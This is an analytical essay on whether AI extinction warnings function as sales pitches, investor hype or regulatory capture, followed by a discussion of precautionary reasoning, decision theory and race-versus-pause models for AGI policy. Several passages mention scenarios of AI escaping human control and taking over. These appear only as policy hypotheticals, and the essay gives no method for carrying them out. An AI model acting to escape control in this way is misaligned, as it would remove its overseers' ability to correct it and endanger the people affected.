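Fear of extinction is harder to use as a sales pitch. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith imagines a salesman whose microwave might wipe out the human race, and says he would call the FBI. Serazio studied more than 70 AI adverts and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The adverts offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, companies would probably use it in their adverts.

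Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* adds that the warnings have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, just when OpenAI and Anthropic need rapid growth to justify their valuations. These objections make it unlikely that the warnings help sell AI to households. They are weaker against the idea that the warnings attract investors, who may want a share of a technology that frightens others.

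### Money and recruits

Hype about a new product usually fades once people can try it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI is different because its promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Almost nothing that happens today can prove them wrong, so investors can keep believing them. He calls this "deep hype". It is likely to appeal to venture capitalists, who fund companies long before they make a profit. People who say they are protecting humanity's future can also present an extreme gamble as a moral duty.

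His analysis is theoretical and rests on statements by AGI's promoters, so it explains how such an appeal could work but not how much money it has raised. Existential risk is only one of the nine kinds of uncertainty he describes, along with what AGI means and when it will arrive, so most of his argument would still apply if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Some of the promises have also become easier to check since 2025, now that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics.

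Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, offer a simpler explanation for the investment boom. They think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the fear. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers, but the objection is reasonable regardless. Meta's example gives it some support. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs at the time, dismissed much of the futuristic speculation, and the company still spent enormous sums on AI. However, Meta could pay for it from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors.

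The clearest known attempt to raise money with a frightening story is Altman's 2017 pitch to US intelligence officials. He warned them about China rather than human extinction, and he did not get the money.

A little evidence suggests that warnings of catastrophe help companies recruit. *„Igrają z naszym życiem”*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, reports that Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously. Anthropic's warnings therefore probably helped it hire an experienced researcher from a competitor. But Coxon resigned four months later over the same concerns, so such a reputation can also lead staff to leave.

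### Rules that hurt competitors

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules it wants instead of the rules the public needs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that this is common because a few large companies have more money than the general public and much more to gain from each clause of a law. AI is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly and regulators know less about it than the companies do. Capture may be easier when legislators are frightened and in a hurry.

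Regulatory capture can hurt small companies because many of the costs of regulation don't depend on a company's size. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for safety audits, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on them, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" based on fear-mongering. He said the company was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, called himself "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White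 House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

R Street, a free-market think tank, makes a version of this charge that doesn't require anyone to be lying. It uses an old theory about laws against Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because legal shops had to close. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. If this is right, a sincere campaigner could help a large company write rules that keep its competitors out.

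California's SB-53, which Anthropic endorsed shortly before Sacks's post, does not require a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model to publish a safety framework. This weakens the claim that Anthropic was using the law against start-ups, although a growing company might worry about crossing the threshold for that requirement. Sacks also had his own reasons to oppose regulation, since venture capitalists make money from start-ups.

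Sacks thinks fear produces too many rules, but critics on the left often predict the opposite. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said that the image of an all-powerful AI "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Both effects could occur in different places, but the same warning can't both mainly increase regulation and mainly prevent it, so a critic who accepts both claims has to say which laws each one explains.

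Plenty of evidence shows that AI companies try to influence regulation in general. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around four political events between 2023 and 2025, including the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture. But a company can lobby without mentioning extinction, and this count does not measure how often the lobbying changed a law.

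### Who counts as an expert

After Coxon resigned, journalists around the world repeated his warning. Ball is dismayed that so few asked where such claims come from, and blames the assumption that the people who make a technology must understand it best. He thinks the industry has encouraged this assumption for years by presenting its founders as geniuses whose work is beyond ordinary people. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how journalists decide who is an expert.

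Gary Marcus points out in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that Coxon's three years inside OpenAI and Anthropic put him in a good position to describe what people there believe, but do not make him an authority on whether humanity will survive. A viewer who hears him make claims about both in one television interview may give them the same weight.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examine how beliefs about the future limit the policies people consider. They compare a statement by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms. They conclude that people who fear extinction favour central control by experts, while Andreessen's side rejects regulation. They also find that some critics of present-day AI think its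 harms are too deeply rooted for reform to work. One document per group is weak evidence about whole movements, but it suggests that other stories about AI limit debate as well as those about extinction.

The academic literature on human extinction from AI is also weaker than its influence might suggest. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers, selected from 233 search results. They found many bold claims with little support, frequent comparisons between AI and human minds, and few discussions of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They argue that such work is already affecting policy, citing a 2023 speech in which the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction, and Yoshua Bengio's appointment to help lead work on the EU's code of practice.

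However, Bengio is an academic, and the warning came from a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, though company executives also signed it. These examples show that people who fear extinction have gained influence, but not that AI companies control how they use it. The same nonprofit helped draft SB 1047, which would have required large developers to test their models and made them legally liable for some harms.

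### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

In 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research linking smoking to disease. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of disputing the findings directly. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives have found a better method. Rather than deny present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, they warn of much larger future ones and suggest that only they can prevent them.

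Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues mainly from timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023, after two open letters and during negotiations over the AI Act, von der Leyen was talking about extinction. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. But ChatGPT had also appeared by then, and it would have alarmed politicians even if the industry had no strategy. The EU also adopted the AI Act in 2024 anyway. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives planned this at a secret meeting.

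The contrast with tobacco is also weaker than he suggests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes calls for more evidence before governments regulate AI, some of them from researchers with undisclosed ties to the industry. These calls arguably strengthen the accusation of self-interest, because a company can cite future dangers when legislators discuss discrimination and a lack of evidence when they discuss future dangers.

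Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such stories distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards.

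One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were over the next ten years, and how serious they would be.

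The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. A negative number for immediate harms would support the distraction claim.

| What people rated | Experiment | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
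| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment is necessary because the researchers had 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would look significant by luck.

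The headlines made people more worried about existential harm but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harm. The one result that supports the critics, a drop of 0.42 points, just missed the threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. That experiment can't rule out a small distraction effect. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true effect on seriousness could range from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. A large effect is unlikely, at least from reading five headlines.

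Years of news coverage or the much louder warnings of 2026 could have a different effect. The ratings also did not force anyone to choose between risks. A person can rate both deepfakes and extinction nine out of ten, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide how many to assign to each.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on institutions, funding and regulators' attention an open question. Swoboda and colleagues do have some evidence about institutions. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophes. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples make it hard to argue that concern about extinction crowded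 out every other problem, but they don't show how much time or money went to each.

A later study suggests that talk of extinction would be a rather weak way for the industry to occupy the public's attention, if that is its aim. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote the paper to advise campaigners and did not test whether one worry displaces another.

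Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, warn that critics can add to the hype about AI. In a typical moral panic, authorities blame a marginal group for society's problems. Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic over AI is unusual because the industry's own leaders encourage it while asking for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules. Protesters who attack "AI" as a single menacing force unintentionally repeat the companies' description of it. Luccioni and LaCroix would rather protesters named the particular system and the company responsible.

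### Telling a warning from a sales pitch

An executive's behavior is useful evidence of sincerity only if sincere and insincere executives would behave differently. Suppose that an executive is as likely to be sincere as not, and that 90 percent of sincere executives would warn about extinction, as would 60 percent of insincere ones. A warning then raises the chance that the executive is sincere only from 50 to 60 percent. Now suppose the executive gives up something valuable, which 30 percent of sincere executives would do but only 5 percent of insincere ones. That alone would raise the chance from 50 to about 86 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a warning.

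Another test is whether a speaker gave similar warnings before having anything to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares were warning about superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and they say they told Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI would probably increase the danger. Altman's record is harder to interpret. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The next year, in a *New Yorker* profile that Smith quotes, he listed an attack by AI among the disasters he was preparing for with guns, gold and gas masks.

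According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Altman listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation to Congress in 2023 but did not mention the threat of extinction. He did speak of existential risk elsewhere that year. Leaving it out before Congress seems less than fully candid, but it doesn't look much like a plan to frighten legislators.

Private documents would be better evidence than public statements, because a sales pitch is of little use in an email that no customer will read. Coxon's resignation post, printed in Croatian by Dalmacija Danas in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, describes executives who choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable and express fear in private. If so, they are hiding some of their alarm, when we would expect them to publicize it if the warnings were advertising. But this is one man's account of conversations, and emails or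 board minutes would be stronger evidence. Swoboda and colleagues mention similar evidence from 2024, when whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks, which would make little sense if the company wanted to publicize those risks.

The evidence is mixed on whether industry leaders who warn of catastrophe will act against their commercial interests. In March 2023 Musk and others signed a letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful models, but Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who signed it paused. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, mainly because of concerns about safety. The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, estimated that the sale would have raised at least $60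 billion, but acknowledged that the company might have been planning a delay anyway. Amodei called for slower development while Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale.

Support for a restrictive rule is stronger evidence of sincerity if the rule would hurt the speaker more than it hurts competitors. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training runs, including Anthropic's, which is a real concession. But if the rule also stopped OpenAI and Google, Anthropic might keep its competitive position. The six-week delay that Anthropic says it imposed on itself is somewhat better evidence, since its rivals did not have to wait.

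Coxon had little to gain from his accusations. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused both companies, so his post could easily have cost him money. Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but those rewards are probably smaller and less certain than the shares he gave up.

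People with no financial interest in AI are not necessarily well informed about it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was maybe 15 percent. She had no AI product to sell, but she also had no special knowledge of how superintelligence would behave. Geoffrey Hinton is a stronger case because he helped invent the technology and left Google so that he could criticise AI freely.

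### Motives and the truth of a claim

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the hype critique on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they concede that some executives may exploit talk of danger. But they argue that whether the talk is profitable has no effect on how a superintelligence would behave, so people have to examine the technology and the arguments about it to find out whether AI is dangerous.

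A warning can benefit the people who give it and still be true. Smoke-alarm sellers benefit when people fear fires, but fires are still a real danger. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), a reply to the *Nature* editorial by the philosopher Huw Price, makes a related point. He recalls the engineers who warned that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the managers who overruled them. People with something to lose often attack the motives of those who bring bad news, so Price thinks decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they affect the credibility of the advice.

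That exception covers much of the debate about AI. Readers can assess Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about training without trusting them, because all the steps are in the book. But Hubinger published no calculation for his estimate of more than 10 percent, so the only reason to believe it is confidence in his judgment, which makes his knowledge, employer and colleagues relevant. The same is true when a company describes an unreleased model that outsiders cannot test.

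Sincerity does not make these warnings reliable, because sincere people can be wrong in the same direction. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible is unlikely to spend a career trying to make it safe, and someone who is certain it will kill everyone is unlikely to help build it. The staff of an AI company are therefore not a random sample of informed opinion, even if they are all honest. People who dismiss the danger, including investors who pay for campaigns against regulation, also have interests and social circles.

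A listener who can't check a claim can still ask whether the speaker is in a position to know it and whether saying it goes against the speaker's interests. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence deserves more trust than his percentage, because he leads that work and the admission embarrasses his employer.

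## Whether a possible catastrophe is reason enough when both sides can describe one

Describing a possible catastrophe does not settle what to do about it, even if the speaker is sincere and well informed, because an equally sincere opponent may describe another. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would kill everyone. In an essay against safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, Andreessen's policy would be disastrous, and Andreessen presumably thinks the same of theirs.

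The problem of symmetry is that opponents can each describe a catastrophe that follows from the other's policy. Philosophers and lawyers encountered this problem long before ChatGPT, in disputes over pesticides, nuclear power and the climate.

### The many-gods objection

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. The mildest versions, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, only bar governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread statement, which a group of environmentalists issued in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and requires the people who want to carry out the activity to prove that it is safe.

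In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the precautionary principle has the same structure. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that each version specifies a harmful effect of an activity, how much people must know about the link between the activity and the effect, and a remedy. In the version Manson called the "catastrophe principle", the effect is catastrophic and people need to know only that the activity could cause it. Both of the main arguments about AI fit this pattern.

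| | Restraint argument | Race argument |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Building ever more capable AI | Holding back while a rival builds it |
| Possible catastrophe | AI escapes control and kills everyone | A dictatorship gains power that nobody can ever remove |
| Remedy | Slow down or stop | Build faster |

Manson's objection comes from a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God, because believers give up little and unbelievers risk eternal suffering. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, there is a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of caution. The mere possibility of hell is then a reason both for and against believing.

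A remedy for one catastrophe might cause another. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, repeats Manson's example, in which cuts to greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarists come to power and the result is nuclear war. That is very unlikely but possible, so under the catastrophe principle, governments should both cut emissions and not cut them. With AI, the opposing catastrophe is more than a philosopher's example, since twelve commissioners who advise Congress took it seriously enough to ask for a new Manhattan Project.

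Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence a rule requires before governments act, the less useful it is in uncertain cases, which are the ones people wanted it for. Waiting for proof may mean acting too late, as supporters of restraint argue, but if governments need only a coherent story, both sides can already meet that standard.

The same problem arises in law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law could in theory require precautionary regulation of AI because scientists still disagree about whether it threatens humanity. But experts also disagree about whether the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others, so a supporter of the race argument could begin from the same kind of uncertainty.

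### Why every option looks forbidden

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts mild versions of the precautionary principle as common sense. He objects to strong versions, which require governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation creates risks too, so he thinks a government that took any strong version literally could neither regulate nor do nothing.

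Sunstein gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might have killed more than 100 people a year. A stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six. Expensive rules also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. By the most pessimistic estimate, every $7 million spent on regulation leads to one death, so the stricter limit might have killed almost 30 people a year. Sunstein admits that researchers dispute these estimates, but anyone who treats a mere possibility of harm as a reason to act can't ignore them.

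In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance to so many people only because they fail to notice some of the risks. People mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, so the dangers of a new technology trouble them more than the cures they might never get. They think of nature as kind and of human intervention as the threat. They fear hazards that come easily to mind, such as air crashes, and overlook others, such as heat waves. They often judge a danger by how terrible it would be, without considering how likely it is. They also concentrate on one problem without considering the effects of the remedy.

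Sunstein was writing about environmental and health rules, but these habits help explain how two intelligent people can each see only one catastrophe. Someone who has watched the film of *AI 2027* can easily imagine a robot takeover, while someone who remembers the Cold War can easily imagine a hostile superpower with a new weapon. A campaigner who demands a halt without asking what China would do is neglecting the effects of the remedy, as is an official who wants to race without asking how China would respond.

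Defenders of the principle can say that one danger deserves more attention because it is larger. Sunstein accepts this, but points out that defenders are then weighing the risks based on the facts and no longer need a special rule for the risk they fear.

### Caring only about the worst outcome

Some philosophers have tried to save the principle by limiting when it applies. They start from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Maximin is far too cautious for general use. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a chance of 15 to avoid a minimum one point lower.

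In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that people should use maximin only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
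4. The threats are realistic.

Gardiner uses the everyday example of buying insurance. A homeowner gives up a small sum, which matters relatively little, to avoid a ruinous loss.

An article on Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that governments should regulate by maximin. AI does seem to meet the first condition, that people can describe the outcomes but not their probabilities. Sunstein mentions it as a possible case in *'We simply do not know'*. The second condition is harder to meet, because someone with cancer cares a great deal about what AI might achieve above the guaranteed minimum.

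Gardiner's conditions also apply only if the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome. If a pause could end in a permanent dictatorship, it does not guarantee one, and a supporter of the race argument could cite the same conditions.

The remaining demand is that threats be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that a doom scenario should pass some minimal level of plausibility before anyone acts on it, which another philosopher, Henry Shue, has called an "anti-paranoia requirement". This rules out Manson's chain from emissions cuts to nuclear war, but it can't decide between two plausible threats. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes the more basic objection to Gardiner that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution, and offers several practices from navigation instead.

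### Large but finite losses

Rendall thinks Manson's objection works only against arguments that treat the loss as infinite or ignore its probability. If a loss is infinite, any chance of it gives an infinite expected loss, so every option that could lead to it looks equally bad. Human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss. A one in 100 chance of it is therefore ten times worse than a one in 1,000 chance, and governments can compare the two.

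He illustrates this with fire insurance. One adviser thinks a house has a one in 10,000 chance of burning down this year, while another thinks the chance is one in 1,000. The owner finds the first adviser somewhat more convincing and gives them a 60 percent chance of being right. The policy costs $200 and would be worth $500,000 after a fire:

0.6 × 0.0001 × $500,000 + 0.4 × 0.001 × $500,000 = $230

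The owner should buy the policy even though the adviser who is more likely to be right thinks it is a waste of money. A government could likewise prepare for an AI catastrophe it considers unlikely, provided the preparation is cheap enough and doesn't make another catastrophe more likely.

Rendall would reserve special caution for a few dangers whose causes are well understood. Scientists can explain, for example, why more greenhouse gas is more dangerous than less. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's warning that people who treat some losses as infinite could justify preventive wars over barely visible shifts in power. Some versions of the race argument come uncomfortably close to that reasoning.

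Some people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that allows for this. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the good ones. For a policy with two possible outcomes, the formula is:

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here u is the value of an outcome and p is the chance of the better outcome. If r(p) is p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person uses an r(p) smaller than p, such as p to the power 2.5. In Buchak's example, severe climate change has a value of −10,000 for future people, and unlimited emissions bring benefits worth 500 if it doesn't happen.

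| Policy | Chance of severe change | Value otherwise | Expected value | Value to a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow emissions | 5% | 500 | −25 | −764 |
| Limit emissions | 1% | 0 | −100 | −248 |

By expected value, the benefits are worth the extra risk. A cautious person disagrees, but would accept the risk if the benefits were large enough. Maximin, which compares policies by their worst outcomes, doesn't favor either policy because the worst outcome is the same under both.

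Buchak thinks governments should be cautious when the main effects will fall on future people, who can't say which risks they would accept. That is a good reason to worry about extinction, but it is also a reason to worry about a permanent dictatorship, which future people would have to live under.

Even an ordinary expected-value calculation can favour delay. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik argues that people could use a transformative technology for billions of years, so they lose relatively little by developing it slowly. He makes an exception for cases where less careful competitors would develop it first, although he would rather coordinate with them than race.

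### Two catastrophes, with numbers

Suppose a government must choose between racing to AGI and pausing. If it races, its AI may escape control, with probability p and loss L. If it pauses, a rival may gain permanent dominance, with probability q and loss D. For simplicity, each path carries only one catastrophe, and the paths are otherwise equally good.

A government that uses maximin looks only at L and D. If it puts both losses at 100, the rule doesn't favor either option. If it puts dominance at 99 instead, it has to pause, even if q is 90 percent and p is one in a million. Minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, doesn't help either, because the government would regret either choice equally if it led to disaster.

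With expected losses, the government should race if:

p × L < q × D, or p ÷ q < D ÷ L

If the two catastrophes would cause equal losses, the choice depends only on which is more likely. Fear could have inflated both probability estimates tenfold without changing which is larger. But if it has inflated only one, the government may choose the wrong option.

Suppose p is 6 percent, and the government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is racing and a 12 percent chance that a racing rival would gain dominance during a pause. Then q is also 6 percent, so the two paths tie.

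The government then asks its intelligence agencies whether the rival has gathered its computing power in one place. The agencies would expect to find this 80 percent of the time if the rival were racing and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. If they don't find it, the chance that the rival is racing falls from 50 to 20 percent, and q falls to 2.4 percent. If they do, the chance rises to 80 percent and q rises to 9.6 percent.

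| What the government learns | Expected loss from racing | Expected loss from pausing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| The rival has not gathered its computing power | 6 | 2.4 | Pause |
| The rival has gathered it | 6 | 9.6 | Race |
| The rival has not gathered it, and better training cuts the chance of lost control to 2% | 2 | 2.4 | Race, narrowly |

These figures do not describe China or any real AI system. They illustrate how evidence about only one path can reverse the decision, even though both catastrophes remain possible and as bad as before.

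The size of the losses matters too. A government might consider extinction three times as bad as a dictatorship, because dictatorships can fall. It should then race only if q is more than three times p, and 9.6 is only 1.6 times 6. Aschenbrenner would reply that a regime with robot police might never fall, which would make the two losses closer in size.

Buchak's cautious weighting makes both paths look worse but leaves their order unchanged. Under it, a 6 percent chance of losing 100 counts as a loss of about 14, and a 2.4 percent chance counts as a loss of about 6. Caution would matter if racing also brought cures sooner, because a cautious government would give those gains less weight.

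The race and restraint arguments therefore have the same form, but the evidence can be much stronger for one than for the other. Answering one warning with an opposite warning shows that the first is not reason enough by itself, but it doesn't show that the two dangers are equally likely. Governments still have to find out which is larger.

### When the dangers depend on each other

Real policies carry a risk of both catastrophes. A country that races may still lose, and a rival's AI may escape control while everyone else pauses. A government also has to consider how its choice would affect what its rival chooses.

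Supporters of racing often see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, partly because racing sacrifices safety for speed and partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. In the example above, suppose that if the government races, a racing rival's chance of dominance halves from 12 to 6 percent, but the chance that the rival races rises from 50 to 90 percent. The overall chance that the rival becomes dominant then falls only from 6 to 5.4 percent, while the government takes on a 6 percent chance of losing control of its own AI.

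However, fear of a shared disaster may not stop anyone from racing to deploy AI. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), every player faces the same catastrophic risk, so the risk cancels out when each one decides when to deploy its AI. Making the catastrophe worse therefore has no effect on the race. A country gains no safety by letting its rival go first if the rival's AI is as likely to destroy it as its own.

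*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, each state would rather pause, provided its rival does too, if the harm from losing control is above a certain threshold. If the harm is extremely high, both states pause. At lower levels, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat. If the harm is below both states' thresholds, they race.

The models seem to differ mainly on whether a state can avoid the catastrophe by holding back alone. If its rival must also hold back, a frightening scenario will persuade the state to pause only if it can check what the rival is doing. Neither model shows how real governments behave, but both suggest that better ways to verify a pause could matter more than another extinction scenario.

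### California's SB 1047

The Center for AI Safety, which warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, was one of the groups behind SB 1047, the safety-testing bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Opponents of the bill warned of a different disaster. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members, saying the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

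The following year, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook adverts about the race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead". Opponents could use the same warning against almost any state law, whatever it required.

Supporters of the bill had to show that testing would catch a dangerous model that a company would otherwise have released, while opponents had to show that the bill would use up America's lead over China. Invoking extinction or China could not prove either claim. If America's lead was six to 12 months, as Amodei estimated in 2026, a few weeks of tests would not have used it up. Fear of legal liability might slow companies down more than the tests would, but this would be harder to measure.

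### Selling chips to China, or refusing to

People have cited the need to beat China as a reason both to restrict chip exports and to allow them. In October 2022, the Biden administration broadly restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer quotes Axios reporters as saying that by January 2025, the administration's every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Amodei wants even tighter controls.

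Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks argued that letting Chinese AI systems run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to develop its own. So each side has a worst case. China may use American chips to reach AGI first, or, if America refuses to sell them, it may build a chip industry that no longer needs America and that supplies much of the world.

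The two camps mean different things by winning, and they also make different assumptions about when AGI will arrive. The case for controls depends on AGI arriving before China can replace the chips, while the case for sales is stronger if AGI arrives after that. A government could roughly estimate both dates and publish its reasons.

Sunstein noticed long ago that interested parties use precaution selectively. European farmers, for example, invoke it against American competitors who rely more on genetically modified crops. Nvidia profits from selling chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would like to buy them. These interests don't show which forecast is right, but they are a reason to ask both companies to put dates on their forecasts.

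### JD Vance reads *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is mainly a warning about losing control of AI, but much of its plot concerns the contest with China, and the only AI that ever shares human goals is American. In the slowdown ending, the president effectively shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A reader could reasonably conclude, as Aschenbrenner argues, that America needs a large lead to be safe.

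In a 2025 interview, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who said he had read the scenario, replied that he didn't know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China.

Some readers of *AI 2027* see Vance's answer as a failure for its authors, because their warning about lost control had reached one of the most powerful people in the world and he was still thinking about China. Others find it impressive that he didn't rule out a pause, since Washington has talked about competing with China for more than a decade. His answer fits both views, and it can't show what the scenario changed because nobody asked him the same question before he read it.

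Vance's reply also shows that both sides can describe a catastrophe. Douthat described AI escaping human control, and Vance answered with China using AI to enslave Americans. He gave no probability for either scenario and did not compare them. But he did ask the right question, whether China would pause too, and a government can investigate that.

### How Chinese analysts describe the race

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, an analyst at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the race story is misleading because it leaves out how much AI still depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source software that cross national borders. Xiao also considers the story harmful. It rewards speed, so each side becomes less willing to share information about risks, and it makes each side so suspicious of the other that officials interpret even a precaution as an attempt to gain an advantage.

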